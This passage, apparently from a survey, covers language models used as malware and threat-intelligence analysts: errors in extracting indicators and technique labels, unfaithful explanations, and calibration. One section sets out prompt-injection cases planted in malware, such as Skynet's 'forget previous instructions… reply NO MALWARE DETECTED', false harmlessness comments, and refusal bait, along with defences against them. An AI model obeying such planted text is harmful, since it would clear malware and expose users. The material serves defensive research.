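CLM-8B's errors were concentrated on random function names. It wrongly confirmed 17.2% of those, or three or four in every 20 on average. One might instead expect random items to be the easiest, since a model that guesses from experience should mostly assume common things. CLM-8B also confirmed 94.5% of the items that were present, so its low error rates elsewhere didn't come from always answering "no".

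CLM-8B never confirmed an absent capability, but it only had to look up the answers in the description, which lists the capabilities that capa found. It might still invent a behaviour when it has to infer one from code. The test also used only yes-or-no questions, so it did not cover reports in which the model selects what to mention.

### Indicators in malicious Python packages

Ryan and colleagues tested models on a task closer to writing a report. They gave 13 models 385 files from 370 malicious Python packages and asked which of 47 types of indicator, grouped into seven categories, each file contained. The dataset has 2,962 labels on individual statements in the code, but a model got credit for naming a type that was present even if it based its answer on the wrong line.

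When each indicator type was weighted by how often it occurs, the models had an F1 of 0.69 for the category and 0.48 for the exact indicator. For exact indicators, precision was 0.70 and recall was 0.41, so the models missed 59% of them. F1 fell to 0.35 when all 47 types counted equally, because the models did worse on rare ones. Individual models ranged from 0.15 (Granite 4.0) to 0.65 (Gemma 4 31B). GPT-4.1 made almost no errors on the simpler task of deciding whether a package was malicious, but it was not the best at identifying what was wrong with it.

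The researchers sorted each response by whether it contained any correct indicators, missed any, or added any that the reference labels lacked. That gives eight possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Correct | Missed | Added | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hit | some | none | none | 0.3% |
| Under-detection | some | some | none | 16.2% |
| Over-detection | some | none | some | 2.1% |
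| Mixed | some | some | some | 73.9% |
| Mismatch | none | some | some | 6.8% |
| Silent miss | none | some | none | 0.7% |
| Correct clean | none | none | none | 0% |
| False alarm | none | none | some | 0% |

The last two outcomes can only happen with benign packages, and this task had none. Perfect answers were rare partly because a file often has eight or nine indicators. Still, 82.8% of the 50,892 usable responses included at least one indicator that was not in the reference labels.

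Models most often added "Install-Time Execution", which they wrongly reported 12,109 times. "Payload Dropper", meaning code that downloads further malware, came next with 10,554 false reports, and only 16% of the models' reports of it were correct. Ryan and colleagues think the models' reaction to familiar syntax causes both these errors and the false alarms on harmless packages.

The models missed 97.2% of combosquatting cases, in which an attacker adds a word to the name of a popular package. Recognising these requires knowing which packages are popular, and the file doesn't contain that information. But missing context can't be the whole explanation, because the models also missed 97.0% of dynamic module imports, which are visible in the code.

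Ryan and colleagues call every added indicator a hallucination, which is too harsh. For example, Qwen3 4B labelled the package upggrade-requests "typosquatting" (a misspelt popular name), while the reference label was combosquatting. The model flagged the suspicious name but gave it a closely related label.

In another case, the reference was wrong. The labels for the secretinspector package included a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but its author had commented out that code, so it would never run. Qwen3 4B instead reported a live shell command that wrote a "You have been pwned" message to a file. The researchers judged its answer more accurate than the reference, yet it counted as a complete mismatch. The 82.8% therefore probably overstates how often the models invented something, though the researchers don't say how many mismatches had this cause.

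### Technique labels

Security teams also want to know which technique from MITRE ATT&CK an attacker used, because the label lets them look up defences and compare incidents. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on material from the daily work of a corporate threat-intelligence team. The models read published articles about attacks, extracted the indicators and assigned technique labels.

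The indicators were mostly right, with a precision of 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for o3-mini, but the technique labels were mostly wrong. GPT-4o's labels had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23, and o3-mini's had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.18. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on security data raised its precision to 0.88 on indicators but lowered it to 0.24 on techniques.

Some of the errors look convincing. One model reported a commit ID, which identifies a change in a code repository, as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. They are easy to confuse because both are long strings of hexadecimal digits. The ID did appear in the article, so the model mislabelled it rather than inventing it. Another answer labelled technique T1556.004 "Bypass User Account Control", although ATT&CK uses that number for tampering with the authentication of network devices.

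Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) saw this kind of mix-up in every model they tested in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*. The models read records of 347 simulated attacks on Linux and could guess up to five techniques for each. Adding the official list of technique numbers and names to the prompt raised the share of attacks with a correct guess for all seven locally run models, by 6.4 percentage points on average. So part of the problem is that the models recall the ATT&CK catalogue poorly, which is easy to fix.

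The rest depends heavily on the model. The best local one, gpt-oss-120b, reached 66.6% when it also received relevant descriptions from ATT&CK, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached 90.9%. (The attacks come from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training.)

Stronger models also did better in an experiment in *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 read sandbox reports on 45 malware samples and had to pick out the files, registry keys and network addresses that the malware was responsible for. The paper also tested two fixed rules on the same task, one that listed everything in the report and one that listed whatever the program had created or modified.

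| Method | Precision | Share of 1,472 indicators found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: everything recorded | 9% | 100% |
| Rule: created or modified | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2 | 51% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 25% |

The models were more precise than either rule but missed more than two thirds of the indicators. The second rule scored higher than the models on F1, with 0.58 against 0.37 to 0.39. Vasan and colleagues put more weight on precision because other organisations use shared indicators as blocklists, and a harmless item on a blocklist causes false alarms for everyone who uses it. That seems right for sharing, but an analyst cleaning up an infected computer would care much more about the indicators the models missed.

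The low recall is also a little less bad than it looks. Many of the indicators were nearly identical file paths produced by a single behaviour, and an indicator counted as found only if the model reported it in at least two of three runs.

On technique labels, the three models had F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.16 for Sigma, a public library of detection rules. Sigma was a weak baseline because many of its rules look for suspicious command lines, which some malware never produces. Techniques that the analysts hadn't found in the reports still made up 41% of Claude Opus 4.8's labels, 34% of GPT-5.5's and 28% of GLM 5.2's. For ten techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. The models had evidently learned these techniques but couldn't reliably determine whether a given report contained evidence of them.

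These scores are far above those in *CyberThreat-Eval*, and the newer models are probably one reason. The inputs also differed (sandbox logs instead of articles), as did the people who wrote the labels. Reference labels for techniques are also often incomplete. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found more technique numbers in the threat reports that ATT&CK cites than ATT&CK had catalogued from those reports. Some of the labels marked wrong in any such test may therefore be right.

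### Why a plausible reason proves little

A model writes its explanation one token at a time, like any other text. If the output format puts the label first, the label is already fixed when the model writes the reason. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the label but doesn't have to. Choi cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which explanations left out factors that had influenced the answer. Choi also cites Lanham and colleagues, who altered the reasoning text and found that models' reliance on it varied by task and model.

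Sometimes the explanation and the verdict come from different runs. Choi's main runs kept only the labels and confidence levels, so Choi later asked three of the models the same question again to study their justifications. Choi notes that the new texts are not the reasons behind the original verdicts. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often changed its verdict between runs, so a few of its justifications may argue for a different label than the original one.

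A correct verdict can also come with a false reason. The malicious package j3y5r disguises its code, runs as soon as another program imports it and executes code that it assembles while running. When Ryan and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B for the package's indicators, the model answered only "typosquatting", which the reference labels don't include. They didn't ask for a verdict, but a detector that blocked j3y5r for typosquatting would reach the correct verdict for a false reason. Project Ire's report on the antivirus killer also combined a correct verdict with a false claim.

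Such cases may not be typical. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) looked only at attack activity that models had correctly flagged. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the true description of the attack supported each explanation. The average ratings ranged from 3.79 for classifying an attack to 4.64 for detecting its spread from one computer to another. Two of the researchers also rated 30 of the explanations and gave slightly higher scores. So explanations of correct detections are often mostly true, but these ratings don't show whether they give the model's actual reasons for its verdict.

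*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) gives an example of plainly false explanations. Language models classified network traffic using the results of several tools, some of which the researchers had corrupted. One uncorrupted check compared the traffic with known examples. In 307 cases a model adopted the corrupted label although this check pointed to the right one, and 88% of the explanations cited the check as support for the wrong label. For an attack that floods a server with traffic, one model wrote that the check favoured "benign". A fixed rule applied to the same number never made this mistake.

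An analyst would find such an explanation persuasive because it cites a real check. The models may have followed a misleading summary of the corrupted results, as the researchers suggest, and then cited the check to justify their verdict. Or they may have misread the check and based the verdict on that mistake. We can't tell which happened from the text of the explanation.

Changing the evidence can show how much a verdict depends on it. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation detection, measured how much each step of an explanation contributed to the probability of the predicted label. Even when the prediction was correct, some steps contributed nothing and others lowered that probability.

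To test a malware detector's explanation, one could delete the address or function it cites and ask for a new verdict. Choi did something similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2 on 182 programs, removing the input fields that list known indicators. Recall for direct verdicts fell by 10 percentage points, so most of those verdicts didn't depend on the removed fields. Choi didn't compare the results with the models' explanations, which would have shown how often a model cites evidence that doesn't affect its verdict.

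### Scoring claims instead of asking for a verdict

One way around the problem is to stop asking the model for a verdict. In Choi's MARS, the model only lists claims about the program, and a fixed formula turns them into a label. Each claim has one of eleven categories, a severity from 1 to 5 and a confidence. The formula ignores the confidence and adds up the rest:

score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity factor)

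The severity factor is 0.55 at severity 1, 1.0 at severity 3, 1.25 at severity 4 and 1.5 at severity 5. The weight is 2.2 for suspicious system functions, 2.0 for signs that a program restarts itself after a reboot, and −1.5 for signs of harmlessness.

For example, a model might claim that a program imports functions for injecting code (severity 4), adds itself to the start-up list (severity 3) and has a trusted signature (severity 3). The score would be 2.2 × 1.25 + 2.0 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.25. Choi set each model's alert threshold using 197 other programs, and a program is "malicious" at twice that threshold. The threshold is 3.025 for GLM-5.2, so the program would be "suspicious", and 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it would be "benign". An analyst who finds that the start-up claim is false can delete it, which lowers the score to 1.25 and makes the program "benign" for both models.

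These claims explain the verdict because they are the formula's only inputs. The model can still invent them, and Choi had no experts check whether they were true.

The main test compared this method with direct verdicts on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, using the same extracted evidence for both. The table leaves out programs for which either method gave no usable answer, so the direct verdicts look slightly more accurate than they do when failures count as errors.

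| Model | Direct verdict correct | Scored claims correct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

Direct verdicts beat claims for all six models. The thresholds weren't the main cause, because direct verdicts stayed 2.2 to 16.1 points ahead in balanced accuracy even when Choi used the test labels to pick the best possible threshold. Gemma3-27B, one of the two models that the provider withdrew, was an exception. Its claims beat its direct verdicts by 16.3 points because it flagged many harmless programs when asked directly.

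The problem may be the formula rather than the claims. Choi chose the weights by hand and varied them at random, but didn't train a classifier on the claims. Basciano and colleagues found that a trained combination of answers ranked files better than a fixed formula for every model they tried, and the same might be true of claims.

In return, the method produces verdicts that people can break down into claims and a formula. Choi recomputed all 9,456 stored verdicts from the saved claims, including 2,366 from models that were no longer available, and got the same labels. An organisation can also change the formula and rescore old files without paying for new model calls. But the labels depend heavily on the formula. The experiment's formula and the default in the MARS software agreed on only 49.5% of them.

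Keeping a trained readout's answers next to its verdict is a weaker form of the same idea. Basciano and colleagues present their 32 answers as the behaviours behind each decision of their combined readout, S1Mal. But S1Mal also uses a score from CLM-8B's embedding, which people can't interpret. The answers alone caught far less of the malware than S1Mal did, so for many files the answers can't be the main reason for the verdict.

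### Matching claims against the source

Ordinary software can easily catch many invented details, without a language model. When a model cites a file path, function name or network address, a program can search the extracted text for it and reject the claim if it isn't there. A program can also check that a technique's number and name match, which would have caught the error with T1556.004.

A text search wouldn't have caught the commit ID, since it was in the article. For errors like that, Chen and colleagues describe a system that compares indicators with outside databases such as VirusTotal. But a hash missing from VirusTotal could be either a mistake or new malware that nobody has uploaded.

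Claims about behaviour are harder to check. MARS can prompt the model to review its own claims and mark each as supported, plausible or unsupported. Choi warns that a second pass by the same kind of model, with the same evidence, may repeat the errors of the first. The formula Choi tested didn't use these marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether they help. The full software has a stricter procedure that validates references to the evidence, but Choi didn't test it.

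*AsmRAG* (2026) used a more independent check. The researchers split 500 explanations of malware into 2,148 small claims, such as "uses XOR-based string decryption". They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the program's assembly code and required it to cite specific instructions before deciding whether the code supported a claim. They withheld the correct malware family and the identity of the system that had written the explanation, and took a majority vote over three runs. On 200 claims that human experts also judged, agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). This suggests that a strong model can do much of the checking if it is given the code.

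Once a check has rejected a claim, the verdict may need to change. With MARS, an operator can delete the claim and recompute the score, as in the example above. If the model gave its verdict directly, the operator can only find out how much the claim mattered by asking the model again.

A claim can also match the source code and still be wrong about what the program does. A search of secretinspector would find a reverse shell, but it is commented out and never runs.

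## Text planted in a file to sway its own verdict

A program's comments and unused strings never run, but a language model still reads them. Some malware authors now add text to their files, hoping to change the model's verdict. Attackers cause these errors deliberately, unlike the ones described so far, and can try again if an attempt fails.

### Why text in a file can sway the model

A conventional antivirus engine keeps its instructions in program code and treats the file as data. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the text extracted from the file as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow the operator and ignore commands in the data, but this is only a learned tendency. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the weakness as a lack of "dependable boundaries" between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

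Planted text can be a command, such as an instruction to report the file as clean, or a false claim that the file is harmless. A model can resist a command by sticking to its original task, but that doesn't help against a false claim, because the task is to weigh the file's contents. The model also can't ignore all text that describes the file, because harmless software is full of such text, including product names and copyright notices.

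*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that false claims of legitimacy swayed verdicts where crude commands failed, and that the effect differed greatly between Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Skynet and other cases in the wild

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program, which its author had named Skynet, looked unfinished. It checked for signs of an analyst's virtual machine, read the user's private login key and started a hidden network connection, but it only printed the stolen data on the screen. It also contained a paragraph telling any AI model to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED".

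Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the command and carried on with the analysis. The company attributes the failure to the author's poor prompt writing and doubts that the attempt was ever close to working. Poor wording is probably part of the reason, but a simple test on two models can't separate its effect from the effect of the models' training against such commands.

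The practice predates Skynet. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces it to FRUITSHELL, a January 2025 script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment telling AI tools that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers, though it contains no code to generate them. Over the next 15 months, the comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four attackers.

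Later attackers often tried to stop the analysis instead of obtaining a "benign" verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Macs and that the company links to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as full disks and expired sessions. SentinelLABS thinks they are meant to make an AI agent abandon the analysis or cut it short. About a month after someone uploaded the program to VirusTotal, none of the service's static engines detected it.

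ESET found a script, used against a target in Ukraine, that contained a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. The Russia-aligned group behind the attack apparently hoped that a model would refuse the request and never examine the malicious code below it. ESET also mentions a JavaScript package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the model's input limit before the model reached the malware.

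Attackers have tried this in e-mail too. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing e-mails written to manipulate both AI assistants and their users.

These cases show that attackers expect language models to read their files, but not that the planted text works. Fetterman counted 84 such samples in four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. An attacker can't rely on that, but adding a comment takes almost no effort.

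### How much detection planted text removes

Basciano and colleagues added 14 planted texts, including commands, claims of harmlessness and false evidence, to their descriptions of malicious and benign Windows programs. The texts shifted 70.50% of CLM-8B's direct verdicts on malware towards "benign", but only 11.05% of its answers to the 32 narrow questions about behaviour. A general statement that a program is safe bears directly on whether it is malware, but much less on whether it injects code into another process.

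The detector built on the 32 answers failed almost completely. The table shows the share of malware each method caught at its usual alarm threshold, which the researchers had set on files without planted text. The last column gives the false positive rate on benign files with the same planted text.

| Method (CLM-8B) | Malware caught, no planted text | Malware caught, planted text | Benign files flagged, planted text |
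|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 6.5% | 0.0% | – |
| 32 questions | 59.5% | 1.5% | – |
| Classifier on the embedding | 88.0% | 72.0% | 23.3% |
| Embedding and 32 answers | 89.5% | 52.0% | 9.3% |

An average of three or four of the 32 answers per file changed, or 11.05%. The readout that combines the answers was trained only on clean files, and most of the changes pushed its score in the same direction. Together, the changes moved the scores of nearly every malicious file below the fixed threshold. Asking narrow questions therefore protects the individual answers far better than the final verdict.

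The classifier on the embedding kept the most recall, but it treated the planted text as a sign of malice and so flagged almost one in four benign files containing it. Adding the 32 answers to the embedding shifted scores towards "benign", which reduced these false alarms but made the detector miss more malware. The false positive rates match 10 and 4 files out of 43, so the benign sample was probably small and the rates are rough.

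These false alarms matter more if harmless programs often contain such text. Security-research tools, for instance, may include examples of planted commands. For ordinary software, the 23.3% figure would greatly overstate the problem, since the same classifier flagged only about 1% of benign files in the main test.

### Why a warning made detection worse

Basciano and colleagues also tried to protect the model with a screen, a program that searches the file's strings for text addressed to an analyst. When the screen found such text, it left it in place and added a warning line to the description. In a small check, the screen caught all 14 planted texts and flagged none of the 10 harmless strings.

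But the warning reduced recall further. On files with planted text, the embedding classifier caught 72.0% of the malware without the warning and 33.0% with it. The combined readout's recall fell from 52.0% to 28.0%.

This happens because a trained readout learns how to use a warning from how often it occurs in each class, regardless of its intended meaning. On the development files, the screen flagged 16.67% of benign descriptions and only 2.00% of malicious ones. If the two classes were equally large, 89% of the files with a warning would be benign, so the readouts learned to treat the warning as evidence that a file is harmless.

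The age of the training malware probably contributed. Those samples date from 2019, before malware authors had much reason to write for language models, so few of the real attacks used to train the readouts would have come with a warning. Training on malware with planted text might produce the right association, but Basciano and colleagues didn't test this. They recommend sending the warning to the analyst and keeping it out of the model's input.

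### Telling the model what to trust

The most common defence is to mark text from the file as untrusted data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. Choi did this in every MARS prompt, then added instruction-like text to the evidence from 91 malicious programs. Averaged over Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma4-31B and GLM-5.2, the recall of direct verdicts rose by 3.0 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

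The average for verdicts computed from scored claims also changed little, falling by 1.5 points, but results differed widely between models. With the planted text, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 28 of the 44 malicious programs it had flagged without it, Gemma4-31B missed 5 of 75 and GLM-5.2 missed none of 64. Since the average barely changed, the models must also have flagged about 29 programs they had previously missed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but Gemini's 28 new misses seem too many for that to be the main cause.

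Choi didn't run the test without the markings, so it isn't clear how much they helped. Markings also don't address false claims, which contain no instruction for the model to ignore. When Choi added benign-looking material instead of commands, the recall of direct verdicts fell by 4.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

An attacker can also imitate the markings. The fake messages in macOS.Gaslight copied the format an analysis system might use to separate file data from its own messages. Basciano and colleagues removed known chat markers from the text before the model read it. This is a sensible precaution, but it only works for markers the software recognises.

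SentinelLABS advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model altogether. This might work for some trained readouts, such as the classifier on CLM-8B's embedding, which ranked files almost as well without quoted strings. It can't work for agent skills, because their instructions are what the scanner has to judge. VirusTotal (2026) designed its skill analysis, which uses Gemini 3 Flash, to summarise what a skill actually does rather than what its author claims. That is the right goal, but the model still has to read the author's text to produce that summary.

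Choi and colleagues tested a stronger prompt, which told Gemini 2.5 Pro that a file's author controls its strings, section names and metadata, and that the model should verify any claims in them. Of 35 malicious programs with planted claims, the model labelled 29 benign without this prompt and 15 with it. It labelled 14 programs benign only without the prompt and none benign only with it, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

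The prompt also raised the number of "malicious" verdicts from 4 to 13, and the combined number of "suspicious" and "unknown" verdicts from 2 to 7. Those last two labels are safer than "benign" if an analyst follows them up. But 15 of the 35 malicious programs (43%) were still cleared, which is far too many for a system that lets files through automatically.

The experiment used only malicious programs, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Legitimate software contains many claims about its maker and purpose, and a model prompted to distrust them all might flag much more of it. Similarly, a cautious system prompt made phishing detectors block more legitimate mail. The distrust prompt needs a test on harmless programs before anyone can say whether it improves the detector overall.

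### Checking claims outside the model

A model can't verify a claim that a file is signed by reading the string that contains it. Ordinary software can check the digital signature cryptographically to determine who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Choi and colleagues propose running such checks before the model sees the evidence and giving the results in a separate field, marked verified, unverified or contradicted. The software could also compare the claimed company with the name on the signing certificate, and the file's name, size and version with records of the real product.

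The model then has less to judge. If a program claims to come from a well-known company but has no valid signature, the software can report that the claim is unverified, however convincing the accompanying text. Choi and colleagues measured only the effect of the distrust prompt, so it is unknown how many of the remaining 15 benign verdicts these checks would have prevented.

Many harmless open-source programs are unsigned, so a missing signature doesn't prove malice. A valid signature doesn't prove that a file is harmless either, since criminals sometimes steal certificates or obtain them under false names. The signature field must also state who signed the file. For example, macOS.Gaslight had an "ad hoc" signature, which anyone can create without a developer certificate. Linux programs often have no signature, and the proposed alternative is to check which software package they came from.

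Identity is also much easier to verify than purpose. Software can confirm that a particular company signed a program, but it can't look up whether the program has a good reason to record the screen. The model still has to judge that, and planted text can influence its judgment.

### Warnings that bypass the model

Fetterman points out that planted text must be in plain language for the model to read it, so defenders can use other software to look for it. A simple text search would catch every script that reused the FRUITSHELL comment, but it would miss new wording. False claims are harder to search for because they resemble the descriptions in legitimate software.

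A broader screen catches more variants but raises more false alarms. Suppose an operator ran Basciano and colleagues' screen on 10,000 programs, 100 of them malicious. At the flag rates from their development files, it would flag about 1,650 harmless programs and two malicious ones. So the warning can't serve as a verdict, even in a separate channel. It is more useful as a note on files that have already reached an analyst, or as a reason to compare the model's verdict with another detector's.

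Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, notes that pattern-matching rules and checks on a program's behaviour, which don't interpret language, still work on files with text aimed at AI tools. In Choi's test, the planted commands changed none of the verdicts from fixed rules. Those rules had caught only 34.1% of the malicious programs in the first place, however, so they could catch some files that a manipulated model clears but couldn't replace the model.

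The main safeguard against text designed to make a model refuse or give up is how the rest of the system handles a missing verdict. A refusal gets the file through only if the system accepts files that have no verdict. The operator can instead send these files to another detector or an analyst, although an attacker who triggers many refusals could still delay the analysis and use up the analysts' time.

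## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Detectors often attach a confidence figure to a verdict. If the figure is reliable, an analyst can review low-confidence verdicts first, and software can act on the others without review. But a confidence of 95% is only useful if about 95% of the verdicts with that figure are right. The figure's reliability depends partly on where it comes from.

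### Four sources of a confidence figure

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model to write one. This works with any model, including hosted ones whose providers don't reveal token probabilities, and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates the number like any other text, so it can write "0.95" even when its verdict is a guess. The result can also depend on how researchers process the reply. For example, the phishing comparison *JEV vs. LLMs* counted a reply with no readable number as 50% confident.

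The model computes the probability of its answer token, such as "Yes", directly, without a random draw. But the provider has to expose this probability, and it becomes useless if the model reasons before it answers. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, ran into this problem at the security company CrowdStrike. They trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B to reason about an alert and then label it malicious or benign. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually written something like "the detection is malicious", so the label's probability is close to 100% whether or not the reasoning is correct.

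A model that answers without reasoning can be overconfident too. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents' decisions outside security, Google's Gemma had an average confidence of 98%, measured from token probabilities, but an accuracy of 79%. Decision models are sometimes underconfident. In the same study, Kev-9B averaged 47% confidence at 62% accuracy.

Operators can also run a model several times on the same input and use the agreement between runs as the confidence. If nine runs in ten say "malicious", the confidence is 90%. This works with most hosted models and reveals unstable verdicts. However, it multiplies the cost, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%.

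The last option is to train a separate judge. Khanna and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of Nemotron to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and answer "correct" or "incorrect". The probability the judge assigns to "correct" is used as the confidence. A judge like this can give low confidence to a verdict that the reasoning doesn't support, but it needs many labelled examples, and the training set here had 388,336 alerts. Without fine-tuning, the same model gave nearly every verdict a confidence of about 73%, so no threshold could separate the reliable ones from the rest.

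A trained judge can also go out of date quickly. Khanna and colleagues used two weeks of alerts to choose a threshold at which 98% of the confident "benign" verdicts were right. The following week, only 90.8% were right, so nearly one in ten alerts confidently called benign was malicious. A simpler model, trained to output only a label, stayed at 98.3%.

The paper nevertheless reports a large gain for the judge, which confidently recognised 64.8% of benign alerts against 21.8% for the simpler model. That comparison is unfair because the simpler model made far fewer errors at its threshold. At a looser threshold, the simpler model recognised 75.6% of benign alerts at 89.2% precision, so the judge's advantage on benign alerts largely disappears. The gain on malicious alerts is more convincing, as the system with the judge caught 53.0% of them at 98.9% precision, while the simpler model caught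 45.7% at 98.1%.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

To check calibration, researchers run a detector on labelled artifacts and sort its verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 60% to 70% and 90% to 100%. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its verdicts that were correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

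The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 200 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 0.05 |

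The ECE is (100/200) × 0.15 + (100/200) × 0.05 = 0.10, so the stated confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show whether the detector is too confident or too cautious, and it can change with the choice of bins. A detector can also get a perfect ECE without separating the verdicts likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. This detector was right on 140 of the 200 artifacts, so if it had stated 70% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero.

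The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over verdicts of (p_i − y_i)²

For the 200 verdicts above, the Brier score is 0.2125. Correcting the two confidence levels to 80% and 60% would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.20, because right and wrong verdicts within each group would still have the same confidence. Stating 70% every time would score 0.21. If a detector scores no better than this constant answer, its confidence figures are of little value as they stand.

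Many studies apply the same formulas to the probability that an artifact is malicious. In that case y_i is 1 for a malicious artifact, and a probability of 5% is a confident "benign". *JEV vs. LLMs*, published in November 2026, did this for 1,500 e-mails, about half of them phishing:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.176 |
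| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 0.218 | 0.232 |

Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and Llama 4 Maverick did only slightly better. Jev had the best scores, but its lead over Nemotron in ECE is far too small to mean much after a single run. The comparison also mixes differences between the models with differences in how they report probabilities, because Jev outputs a probability directly while the other three models wrote theirs as text.

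In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026), models wrote short Python programs and then estimated the probability that their own code was secure. The results therefore give little evidence about how well a model judges someone else's code, but they show how easily calibration scores can mislead.

All three models were overconfident when they wrote their confidence as a number. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of this overconfidence arose because the prompt told the model to assume that its program worked, but the researchers counted every program that failed its functional tests as insecure. A harmless program with an ordinary bug therefore made the model look overconfident about security.

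The study also reports an ECE near zero for a measure it calls sampling-based consistency. For each task, the model wrote 20 programs, and the share that passed the tests became the confidence for all 20. This confidence is computed from the correct answers, so it is bound to match them, and it can't be calculated for a new file whose label is unknown.

In another method, the model listed possible vulnerabilities before it stated its confidence. With this method, GPT-4o-mini's ECE fell from 0.55 at temperature 0 to 0.12 at temperature 0.6, mostly because its confidence moved closer to the average success rate of 14%. Its Brier score at temperature 0.6 was 0.15, worse than the 0.12 it would have scored by stating 14% for every program.

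### Correcting the scale

If a detector's confidence is wrong in a predictable way, operators can correct it. They collect labelled artifacts that the detector wasn't trained on, fit a function that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies, and apply it to new verdicts. Two common methods convert the probability p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), adjust z, and convert the result back to a probability with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

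- Temperature scaling computes σ(z / T), with a single fitted number T. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%. With T = 2, 95% becomes 81% and 65% becomes 58%, close to the true 80% and 60% in the example above. A probability of 50% never changes, so this method can't correct a detector that leans towards "malicious" or "benign" overall.
- Platt scaling computes σ(a × z + b). The extra number b shifts all the log-odds up or down, which corrects that kind of lean.
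- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the stated probability goes up. It would map 95% to 80% and 65% to 60% exactly. It can correct more complicated errors, but with few labelled artifacts it may fit chance patterns.

Basciano and colleagues tried all three on their malware detectors and kept the one that worked best on validation files. For CLM-8B's direct verdict, isotonic regression lowered the ECE to 0.048, while Platt scaling left it at about 0.10. The table shows several detectors before and after correction. The Brier scores are for the corrected probabilities, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

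| Detector | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, direct verdict | 0.369 | 0.048 | 0.206 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct verdict | 0.303 | 0.016 | 0.183 | 0.74 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, direct verdict | 0.154 | 0.032 | 0.154 | 0.86 |
| CLM-8B, classifier on the embedding | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| Extracted facts, no language model | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.99 |

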